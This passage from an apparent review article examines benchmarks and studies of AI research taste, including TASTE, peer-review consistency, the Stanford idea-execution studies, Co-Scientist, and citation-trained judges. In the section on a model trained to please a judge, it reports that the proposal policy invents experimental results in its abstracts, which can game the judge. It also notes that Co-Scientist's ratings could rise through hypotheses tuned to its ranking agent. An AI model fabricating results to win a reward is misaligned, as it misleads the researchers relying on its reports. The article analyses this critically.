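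The transcripts suggest why. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, summarised and classified 129 disagreements. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Conversation can fix these problems, which account for about a third of the disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. When partners converge on questions like these, one may have heard a good argument or simply given way, and the scores look the same in both cases.

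The researchers may also have conformed to the views of their wider community. All ten came from two neighbouring institutions, the MATS fellowship and the research centre Constellation. Talking may have reminded both pairs of the same assumptions, which would make the pairs agree more whether or not the assumptions were correct.

### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees to test how far expert judgements of research agree. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports different decisions on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%) in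 2021. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 committees therefore agreed on 77% of papers, the same rate as the TASTE researchers. But committees reject most papers, so they would agree on about 65% even if they accepted the same share at random. Their agreement was roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect, while the TASTE researchers' was just over halfway. The comparison favours TASTE, because its filters remove close calls that a conference has to decide. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted certain borderline decisions as agreements, the 2021 disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%.

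A fairer comparison uses individual reviewers and unselected papers. Cortes and Lawrence adjusted the 2014 scores for how harsh each reviewer was, then split what remained into a part that reviewers shared and a part particular to each reviewer. The two parts had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27. If both parts are normally distributed, as their model assumes, two reviewers would put a random pair of papers in the same order about two-thirds of the time. The TASTE researchers reached this level of agreement only after discussion and filtering.

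The TASTE researchers also had a harder job than conference reviewers, who see finished papers with results and of widely varying quality. The TASTE proposals were short plans from a single model, already selected for quality, and only 20 of the researchers' 1,071 scores were 5s.

The conference data give little evidence that discussion alone improves agreement. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when reviewers first submitted them and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Beygelzimer and colleagues also cite a 2012 study of medical grant proposals in which Fogelholm and colleagues found that panel discussion did not improve reliability. These results fit the unfiltered TASTE figures and suggest that the confidence ratings contributed at least as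 much to the higher agreement as the conversations did.

### What the filters remove

The four researchers on each prompt could make up to 540 judgements comparing proposals for the same prompt, and the benchmark includes only 18 such pairs. Some of the discarded judgements were surely careless or guesses, but experts also disagree in stable ways.

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare research directions. After 15 comparisons from each person, their system could predict individual preferences, including opposite choices on the same pair when each direction was better on a different criterion. Disagreement that a model can learn to predict isn't random error. The argument over jailbreaks looks like this kind of disagreement, since one researcher favoured a sound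 first step and the other favoured novelty. Such pairs tend to get similar scores or hesitant ratings, so a confidence filter and a two-point rule are likely to remove them. But people who allocate research money spend much of their time making these choices between good proposals with different strengths.

Filtering by confidence also gives researchers who are sure of most things more influence over the answer key than those who recognize the limits of their expertise. Two researchers supplied 38 and 27 of the 92 labels, so models are judged largely against their taste, although other researchers checked the labels. Four researchers supplied none. Before the limit on repeated proposals was applied, one person accounted for 110 of 166 labels.

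Judges can also agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would be perfectly consistent if both chose the papers with the most references. They add that when errors are unavoidable, some variation between judges can be useful because it keeps one type of paper from being rejected every time. A benchmark that keeps only shared judgements would reward a model for learning any shortcuts the experts share.

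TASTE doesn't go that far, since Baig and colleagues filtered by confidence and score gap rather than by agreement. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside scores contradict the label. The full dataset, which they share with safety researchers on request, also includes each person's scores and comments. Somebody could use it to build a test in which models predict how experts will divide and why. Such a test still wouldn't show whether the proposals experts prefer lead to better results, because nobody has carried out the proposals.

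### How the models performed

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Each model estimated the probability that a particular researcher had scored one proposal higher than another. Fable 5 matched 60% of the labels, Kimi K3 59% and Grok 4.5 58%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general agentic tasks, matched 51% and 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the fewest, at 41%.

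The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking means little. Only Fable 5 scored more than two standard deviations above chance, and it barely did. This is weak evidence that it did better than guessing, because if all 19 models tested had guessed independently, the expected top score would be about 60%. The gap between Fable 5 and the experts' 77% is harder to explain by chance, but only the experts had discussed the proposals with a partner.

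More reasoning helped Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. When it scored proposals one at a time, it rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats.

The models' scores also depended on the instructions. Showing models the rubric the researchers had used raised Fable 5 from 46% to 60% and Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%, but Kimi K3 only from 58% to 59%. Adding examples of the researchers' past judgements raised Kimi K3 to 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54%, while Opus 5 dropped from 51% to 41%. The models' written justifications show that they often drew crude rules from the examples, such as that a certain researcher marked down projects that relied on synthetic data. Opus 5 did much better, at 62%, when asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction of somebody else's. A change of wording can therefore change a model's score by more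 than the gap between first place and the middle of the table.

### Order, prompts and misplaced weight

Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to the order in which the proposals were presented. Swapping the two proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's probability estimate by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 4 for Fable 5. Part of this change was inconsistency unrelated to order, because Qwen3.7-Max's answers also moved by 16 points when it got the same question again in the same order. The benchmark averages each model's answers over both orders, which cancels any consistent bias towards the first or second proposal, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to score worse.

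The models' other fault is giving too much weight to how well a proposal answers its prompt. In the rubric, researchers and models were both instructed to ignore this, since all the proposals answered well enough. But on pairs with a shared prompt, 42% of the models' justifications rested mainly on fit with the prompt, against 5% on other pairs. Fable 5 matched only 31% of the labels on the 18 shared-prompt pairs, and 47% with the prompt hidden. Hiding the prompt raised five leading models' agreement with the labels on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few pairs. Removing the prompt only brought Fable 5 up to about chance, so something else must also be wrong.

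In a further analysis, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' judgements of importance correlated closely with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but hardly at all with the researchers' labels. Their judgements of novelty did correlate with the labels (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no relation to the models' own preferences. Apparently, the models could recognise the novelty that these researchers rewarded but gave it little weight when choosing.

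### Other tests of research taste

TastyBench, which Mahajan and colleagues released in 2025, avoided disagreement between expert judges by not using any. They ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly each gathered citations, and asked models to predict the ranking from short summaries. The leading models of the time all did about equally badly. Citations are easy to collect as labels, but TastyBench had no human score for comparison, so it couldn't show whether experts would have done better. TASTE has that comparison, but its answer key rests on a few people's opinions.

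*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) introduced the similarly named TASTE-BENCH, which covers choices that arise during long research and engineering tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score, 59.7%. This is not directly comparable to Fable 5's nearly identical score on TASTE, because TASTE-BENCH counts an answer only if the model chooses correctly with the two options presented in both orders. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%.

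The models tested on TASTE predate the autumn's releases, and other benchmarks suggest that newer models have improved unevenly. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models receive a fixed research problem and design a series of experiments to solve it. To reach the same score, the best human expert on each task used 2.3 times as much compute as Opus 5.5, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37). The score depends on a measured result, so the model doesn't have to match anybody's taste.

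Newer models do less well at choosing ideas than at proposing them. *rTaste* (2026) had agents read a new paper, propose five inexpensive follow-up experiments and pick the best. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced most of the ideas that the judges considered non-obvious and beyond the original paper. However, there was no evidence that the agents' final choices were better than the first ideas they wrote down.

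*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, and finds a similar split. GPT-6.2 Astra's study designs beat Snyder's 93% of the time, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026). But in choosing which questions to study, every OpenAI model won less than half of its comparisons, and only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder.

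## Ideas judged before and after they are carried out

Nobody has carried out the TASTE proposals, so the researchers who scored them can't find out whether they were right. A team at Stanford University checked expert scores against finished work in two linked studies of ideas in natural language processing (NLP). In the first, experts scored written proposals. In the second, other researchers spent about 100 hours each carrying out some of those proposals, and a new group of experts scored the results. The scores for the proposals barely predicted the scores for the finished work.

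### Proposals that looked more novel

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas; 24 people did both. All the ideas were about prompting, which means improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions instead of training it further. Writers picked one of seven topics, such as coding, safety or factual accuracy, and had ten days to write. Each received $300, and the five whose ideas scored best received another $1,000.

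An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied a matching idea for every topic that a person picked. For each topic, it generated 4,000 rough ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked the distinct ones. Si and colleagues gave the people and the agent the same template and had a language model rewrite every proposal in a uniform style, so that reviewers would not favour one source for its prose. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the two sources apart were right half the time.

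On a scale of 1 to 10, the agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. For expected effectiveness, the agent's ideas averaged 5.47 and the human ideas 5.13, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with those for feasibility (0.10), so a proposal could score well overall without seeming practical.

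The human ideas were not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also agreed with each other only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### Carrying out 43 of the ideas

For the second study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, signed up 66 researchers, of whom 43 finished. Each researcher named some preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea from those topics without knowing its source. Random assignment kept people from choosing the ideas they found most promising. Of those who finished, 19 carried out a human's idea and 24 carried out a model's. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a paper of at least four pages. They earned $20 an hour plus $600, and could later publish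 the project as their own. One participant dropped out because the idea was so vague that they would have had to invent the method, and the others who dropped out did so for personal reasons.

The executors could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They listed every change they wanted, and Si and colleagues checked the lists. Typical changes were a newer language model, a more suitable dataset or a stronger baseline (an existing method to compare against). One model-written proposal called for data that did not exist. Human ideas averaged 2.9 changes and model ideas 3.1.

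Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project. They rated the two groups of projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for model ideas) and equal in code quality.

The rule against changing the method was unclear where a proposal did not fully specify one. *IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 24 model-written proposals and found that seven had left open a decision that defined the method, which the executor then made. Those seven projects therefore tested the executor's interpretation as well as the idea. This is more likely to have helped the model ideas than to have hurt them, because an experienced researcher would probably fill such a gap sensibly.

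### Scores before and after

These are the average scores out of ten for the 43 executed ideas.

| Measure | Model ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, as proposals | Model ideas, executed | Human ideas, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

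As proposals, the model ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Once executed, they scored lower on all four. These differences are significant for every measure in the table except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts separately. But several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about where good ideas come from, and if each project counts once, none of the differences is significant. Si and colleagues therefore could not confirm their preregistered hypothesis that the two kinds of idea would differ once executed.

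Si and colleagues got a clearer result by comparing how far the scores fell after the ideas were carried out. On effectiveness, model ideas lost 1.88 points and human ideas lost 0.05. Model ideas lost significantly more on all four measures. The result is clearer mainly because the comparison adds two gaps together, the model ideas' lead of 1.17 points as proposals and their deficit of 0.66 afterwards. Si and colleagues say that comparing each idea with itself removes differences in quality between ideas, but this works only if ideas that score well the first time tend to score well the second time, and here the two scores were almost unrelated.

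Part of that lead was probably luck. Across the whole first study, model ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness and human ideas 5.1, but among the ideas that people happened to execute, the averages were 6.00 and 4.83. When noisy scores are unusually high, a second set tends to be lower even if nothing has changed. Measured from the whole-study averages, the swing against the model ideas would be about 1.1 points instead of 1.8.

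The correlations within each group are the most direct evidence of whether judgements of a proposal predict its outcome. For effectiveness, the correlation between the two scores was 0.17 among model ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For excitement among model ideas it was −0.32, so the proposals that excited reviewers most tended to become the less exciting projects. With 24 projects, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one from about −0.25 to 0.54, and disagreement between reviewers would make any real relationship look weaker. Expert scores might therefore have some predictive value that this study was too small to detect, but using them to choose among these particular ideas would have helped a funder very little.

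Few of the ideas worked well. On the scale for finished projects, an effectiveness score of 3 meant that a method was mostly on a par with existing ones, and a 5 meant mixed results with small gains. Both groups averaged between 3 and 5.

### Why the verdicts changed

Si and colleagues compared the written comments from both rounds. People reviewing a proposal often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a plan for reducing social bias in models was "pretty hard to predict" but would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of finished projects based their scores largely on the results. One marked down a method for generating empathetic replies because it barely improved on simply asking the model for empathy. Seeing real experiments also led reviewers to notice missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs, which they had almost entirely overlooked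 in the proposals.

A smaller part of the explanation is that the agent planned overly ambitious studies. For six of its ideas, the executors replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One of these proposals had included ratings by native speakers of several languages, which impressed a reviewer. A reviewer of the finished project then complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. Excluding all six ideas did not change the findings.

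This account explains why scores might fall, but not why the scores of human ideas mostly held steady, since reviewers could give any proposal the benefit of the doubt. Perhaps they gave it more to the model ideas because those seemed more novel. Or perhaps the human writers had a practical sense of what tends to work, which reviewers couldn't reward because it didn't show in the proposals. The studies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

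*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) took 26 ideas that researchers had developed and carried out, and compared them with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in ten cases, and letting the judge search the literature did not prevent this. Since nobody ran the rewrites, some of those ten may have been better, but the judge had no way to know which.

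It is unclear how far the Stanford results extend beyond prompting research, where an experiment needs little equipment and one person can finish it in three months. Reviewers might predict more accurately in a field with well-tested theory, or less accurately where a project takes years. All the model ideas came from an agent built on a June 2024 model, so their scores are poor evidence of how good current models' ideas are. The finding about human reviewers may last longer, because reviewers still have to judge proposals without seeing results.

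### A tournament of hypotheses

A system that generates thousands of ideas needs some way to choose among them before anyone runs an experiment. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Co-Scientist does this with a tournament. A scientist states a research goal, and several agents based on Google's Gemini model propose, criticise and revise hypotheses. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in simulated scientific debates, and each result changes their Elo ratings, a scoring system used in chess.

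An Elo rating is in effect a Bradley–Terry score on a different scale, where a 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning. Unlike a score fitted to all the matches at once, though, the system updates it after every match. A hypothesis's rating changes by $K(S - P)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $P$ is its chance of winning according to the ratings before the match, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. If hypothesis A is rated 1400, hypothesis B is rated 1200 and $K$ is 32, a common value in chess, A's rating rises by about 8 points if it wins and falls by about 24 if it loses. The loss changes the rating more because an unexpected result is more informative.

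Gottweis and colleagues found that, across 203 research goals, the best hypotheses from later in a run had higher ratings than those from earlier. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses also came to be rated above the best guesses of the experts who set the goals. But the ratings come from comparisons made by a language model, so a rising rating means that later hypotheses win more of those comparisons. The system also passes on patterns from past wins and losses to the agents that write new hypotheses. The ratings would rise whether these patterns led the agents to write scientifically better hypotheses or ones that the ranking agent is more likely to pick.

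Human experts favoured Co-Scientist less strongly. On 11 of the goals, they ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5.

The laboratory tests are better evidence, because how well a proposal is argued cannot affect their results. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and experts helped choose which to test. Several drugs and combinations selectively killed leukaemia cells in laboratory cultures, at concentrations that doctors could realistically use. Co-Scientist also proposed new treatment targets for liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, and acting on them reduced signs of scarring in small lab-grown models of human liver tissue.

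In the third test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA end up in many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but had not published it. Co-Scientist proposed the same mechanism, in which the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. So the system reached a correct explanation that it couldn't have copied from a published paper on the finding. But the researchers had chosen the question, and they knew it had an answer worth finding.

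Gottweis and colleagues showed that Co-Scientist, working with experts, can produce hypotheses that hold up in the laboratory, but not that the drugs or targets would help patients. It is also unclear whether the tournament picks the right hypotheses. To find out, someone would have to test high-rated and low-rated hypotheses for the same goal in the laboratory and compare how often each kind succeeds.

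### Predicting results without running the experiment

Another approach is to train a model on how past ideas turned out instead of on what people thought of them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers. Each pair had results on at least three benchmarks, and the method that won on most of them counted as better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included a newer idea. With a tool that searched earlier papers, the trained model picked the better method 77% of the time. Before this training, GPT-4.1 did about as well as guessing, as did the other leading models of the time.

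Wen and colleagues also asked 25 NLP researchers to judge 45 of the pairs, with five researchers per pair. The majority choice was right for 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained model was right for 64.4%. That is a difference of seven pairs, too few to measure the model's advantage precisely. There is clearer evidence that the researchers found the task very hard. They agreed with their own group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. Some were apparently swayed by impressive mathematics, since they did badly on pairs in which the more mathematical method was worse.

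The trained model did not appear to rely on simply choosing the newer method, which usually wins in published papers. Its accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead it to choose them. It slightly favoured longer and more specialised ideas.

Wen and colleagues then tested the model on the Stanford projects, pairing each proposed method with its baseline. The model was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always picking the baseline might also have scored well, because many of the proposed methods failed to improve on theirs.

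A much smaller model reached similar accuracy on a different set of pairs. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters, which picked the winner 77.1% of the time. GPT-5, without special training, did so 61.1% of the time. The leaderboard labels are less clean than those of Wen and colleagues, who only compared methods tested in the same paper, because two leaderboard entries may differ in tuning or data as well as in the idea. Mule and colleagues also left out pairs with nearly equal results, which are the hardest to predict.

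Neither model does much to help someone understand why an idea will fail. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%. Mule and colleagues' version that explains its choices did better, at 71.4%, but a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model reached its prediction. Both teams also made the task clearly defined by fixing the benchmark in advance. Their models predict which method will score higher, but people still have to decide whether the benchmark measures anything worth improving.

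Within those limits, a record of past experiments can help more than a stronger model. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and four universities, covers over 2,600 experiments on training and running language models in nine research settings. The researchers gave models lessons from earlier experiments in a setting and asked them to rank changes whose results the models had not seen. The lessons raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. When an automated research system used the predictions to choose which experiments to run, its best improvement was 15.8% larger with lessons from the same setting and 11.6% larger with lessons from other settings. The experiments behind these tests took more than 171,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, so such predictions take little computing only when a large number of experiments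 have already been run.

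## Learning research judgement from citations and publication records

Wen and colleagues could train a model on how past ideas turned out because machine learning papers report scores on shared benchmarks. Few other fields measure results so consistently, but every field has records of which papers researchers cite and which manuscripts journals accept. These choices are observed behaviour rather than stated preferences, and they cover millions of papers, so developers can take labels from them without surveying anyone.

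Citations are hard to interpret as labels. A researcher may cite a paper because it is excellent, because everybody else cites it, or because its topic is currently popular. A model trained to predict citations learns from citations made for all of these reasons.

### A judge trained on citation counts

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure a paper's impact by the citations it can expect over all future years:

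$$I = e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + \cdots$$

Here $e_t$ is the expected number of new citations in year $t$ after publication, averaged over the ways events might have gone. Two papers can both have infinite sums, so Tong and colleagues compare their running totals. If one paper receives five citations every year forever and another receives three, the first paper's lead grows by two a year without limit, so it has the higher impact.

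Expected citations over unlimited time can't be observed, so the training labels use the citations that papers had received so far. Tong and colleagues started from 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subject category and a similar date, and kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. For example, they would exclude a pair with 100 and 75 citations because the gap is only 25% of 100. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

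The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of the two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. GRPO trains it with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Tong and colleagues used this task, which has a formal check, in place of the fuzzy task of deciding which paper is better, so the judge can only learn as much about merit as citation counts reflect.

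### How well the judge predicts

The main test used 1,000 pairs with wider citation gaps, in which the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. As on TASTE-BENCH, a model had to answer correctly with the two papers shown in both orders, so independent guesses would score 25%. The table gives results for the larger of the two main judges, which Tong and colleagues trained from Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

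| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric scores) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the main test, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. The trained judge got 11 more pairs right per 1,000, too small a lead to show that it is better, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science. Still, training made a fairly small open model about as accurate as a leading commercial one.

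Some of the larger gains have less to do with taste. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but much of what it learned was to compare the papers at all. Its starting score was far below chance, which suggests that it nearly always picked the same position, regardless of the paper.

A model may also remember which older papers became famous. To rule this out, Tong and colleagues separately tested 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after the release of the Qwen3 models. The larger judge's accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory does not explain the gain. However, this test used citation counts from July 2026, when the papers were seven to eleven months old. The definition of impact has no time limit, but the cleanest evidence covers less than a year after publication, the period when a fashionable topic helps a paper most. Tong and colleagues acknowledge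 that some papers attract few citations at first and become influential later.

In a separate test, they trained a judge only on computer science. Its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% for the judge trained on every field. In mathematics it rose from 79.9% to 83.3%, compared with 89.7%. Some of what makes a paper citable therefore carries over between fields, but the judge has to learn most of what it learns about physics and mathematics from those fields.

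All these figures are well above the 60% that the best model scored on TASTE in the main comparison, but TASTE compares short plans written by a single model, while here the judge reads abstracts of finished papers whose outcomes differed widely.

### A second model, trained to please the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller, 4-billion-parameter judge to train a model that proposes ideas. They gave the model the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and asked for the title and abstract of a follow-up. An unwritten paper has no citation count, so the judge has to supply the reward.

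It does this through a tournament. The policy writes a group of $G$ ideas for the same paper, and the judge compares each idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an idea with $k$ wins earns

$$r = \frac{k}{G - 1}$$

In a group of four, ideas that win three, two, one and none of their comparisons with the others earn rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The experiments used groups of eight ideas, which take 28 comparisons per group.

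Every comparison has exactly one winner, so the average reward is always 1/2 and can't show whether the policy's ideas are improving. To measure improvement, Tong and colleagues had three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, vote on whether the trained policy's idea or the original model's would attract more citations. The 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5% of 200 contests, and the 4-billion-parameter policy won 76.5%. On papers from later in 2025, they won 83.0% and 76.0%, respectively. Against ideas from the three voting models, the larger policy won 54.2% on average, up from 30.3% before training.

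No person judged the ideas, and nobody carried them out. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by reporting that it picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of pairs in their citation benchmark. But the benchmark used real papers, and the Stanford studies found that even experts' scores for proposals barely predicted how the finished projects would fare.

As a control, Tong and colleagues trained the larger policy again, using as the judge an ordinary language model that had never trained on citation pairs. That policy won 73.0% of its contests. Since 50% would mean no improvement, the ordinary judge accounts for 23 points of the gain and the citation training for another 8.5. On the later papers, the figures are 20.5 and 12.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to write what language models already prefer. Some of that preference may reflect real knowledge of good research,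 but the panel also consists of language models and may share the judge's preferences.

The policy writes its ideas as abstracts, so it can easily exploit the judge by inventing results. The judge learned to compare abstracts whose results came from real work. In one published example, the trained policy proposed a new way of encouraging a model to explore during reinforcement learning. It wrote in the abstract that the method found more correct answers in mathematics, coding and science, although nobody had run an experiment. The original model's abstract also contained invented results.

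Results help predict citations. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, trained simple models to pick the more cited of two papers on computational linguistics. The models were right 66.5% of the time when given the title and abstract, and 61.5% when given only the research hypothesis. A policy that can invent its results could therefore raise its reward by inventing better ones, and a panel that reads the same abstracts would not notice. Li and Chen saw a related error in a pilot study, where a text-only judge gave credit for bold claims that nobody had checked and marked a rival proposal down on originality for citing earlier work.

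Other researchers already use the 30-billion-parameter judge to evaluate research proposals. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) compares model-written proposals with reconstructions of proposals that the US National Science Foundation funded, and reports how often the judge predicts that the model-written one would lead to more citations. This measure uses predicted citations as a proxy for actual citations, which are themselves a proxy for quality.

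### What a citation count measures

Tong and colleagues defend citations by appealing to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that good critics could set a standard of taste by agreeing with one another. A citation count is a much looser standard, because it weights all citing authors equally and counts a mention in a long list as much as a citation of the method on which a whole study depends.

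*MIRAI* (2026), a study of how to predict high-impact research, moves closer to Hume by using PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves highly cited. This may identify milestones better, but it also gives more influence to whoever is already at the centre of a field. *MIRAI* also lists other complaints, including that citation counts can be manipulated, differ greatly between fields, and disadvantage new papers and early-career researchers.

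Citations can also reflect fame. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, treats them as a proxy that prestige can affect through visibility, networks and resources. It adjusts for how widely cited the authors already were, so that the Matthew effect, the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit for similar work, is not mistaken for quality. When groups of academics define research quality themselves, they tend to leave citations out. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), they usually name rigour, originality and significance. Of these three, citations are probably most informative about significance.

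Hoepner and colleagues compared review scores with citations for 15,002 accepted papers. The correlation between the average review score and the logarithm of citations per month was 0.193, so either measure accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.148 at ICLR and about 0.1 or lower at NeurIPS. They point out that the popularity of authors and fields affects citations regardless of the quality of the work. The two measures plainly can't both track quality closely, but the low correlation doesn't show that reviewers are right, since they often disagree with one another.

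Tong and colleagues have two replies. First, their matching removes differences in age and much of the difference in field size. Second, because topics within a subject category can still differ in popularity, they added two stricter tests. One used 541 pairs in which both papers had links to the same computer science academic, and the other used another 245 pairs whose abstracts had closely similar content. Training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on both tests, so the judge must have learned more than which laboratories and broad topics do well.

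But these tests do not correct the labels the judge learned from. If famous laboratories favour a certain kind of project, papers of that kind get extra citations, and the judge can learn to prefer them without seeing an author's name.

They also reply that the judge predicts measures it never trained on. Its 88.5% on ICLR review scores can be consistent with a correlation of 0.148 because the two figures describe different papers. Tong and colleagues kept only submissions from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, after dropping those on which reviewers disagreed most. The papers in a typical pair were 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. Hoepner and colleagues studied accepted papers, which reviewers had mostly liked. The ICLR result shows that the judge can separate excellent submissions from terrible ones, which is useful for screening, but it is little evidence that the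 judge can choose among good ones.

The result for Altmetric scores may even count against the defence, because a judge that had learned to recognise fashionable work would do well on them. These scores track mentions on social media, in the news and elsewhere, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure attention, not scientific quality.

### Publication records in eight social sciences

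The decision to publish a paper also leaves a record, and it comes before the paper's citations. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, argue that this record is a better signal than citations, because reviewers deciding whether an idea deserves attention cannot see its future citations. The two records seem to contain different information. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) used six other measures of a paper to predict each one, and the best model explained 74% of the variation in citation impact but only 17% of the variation in journal impact.

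Gong and colleagues asked experts to sort the journals of eight fields, from psychology to public administration, into four tiers. They reduced each article to a pitch that gave only its question and theoretical framing, without methods, results or names. They then fine-tuned small language models on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field, each labelled with its journal's tier, and tested them on newer articles. The models learned directly from these labels, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning. Training three models in each of the eight fields took about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a data-centre chip.

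Guessing would give the right tier 25% of the time. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, where Gong and colleagues also recruited people, the best model scored 59.2%. The 48 journal editors and board members scored 36.2% individually, and their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tie. The majority vote of 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers scored 40.8%. Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%.

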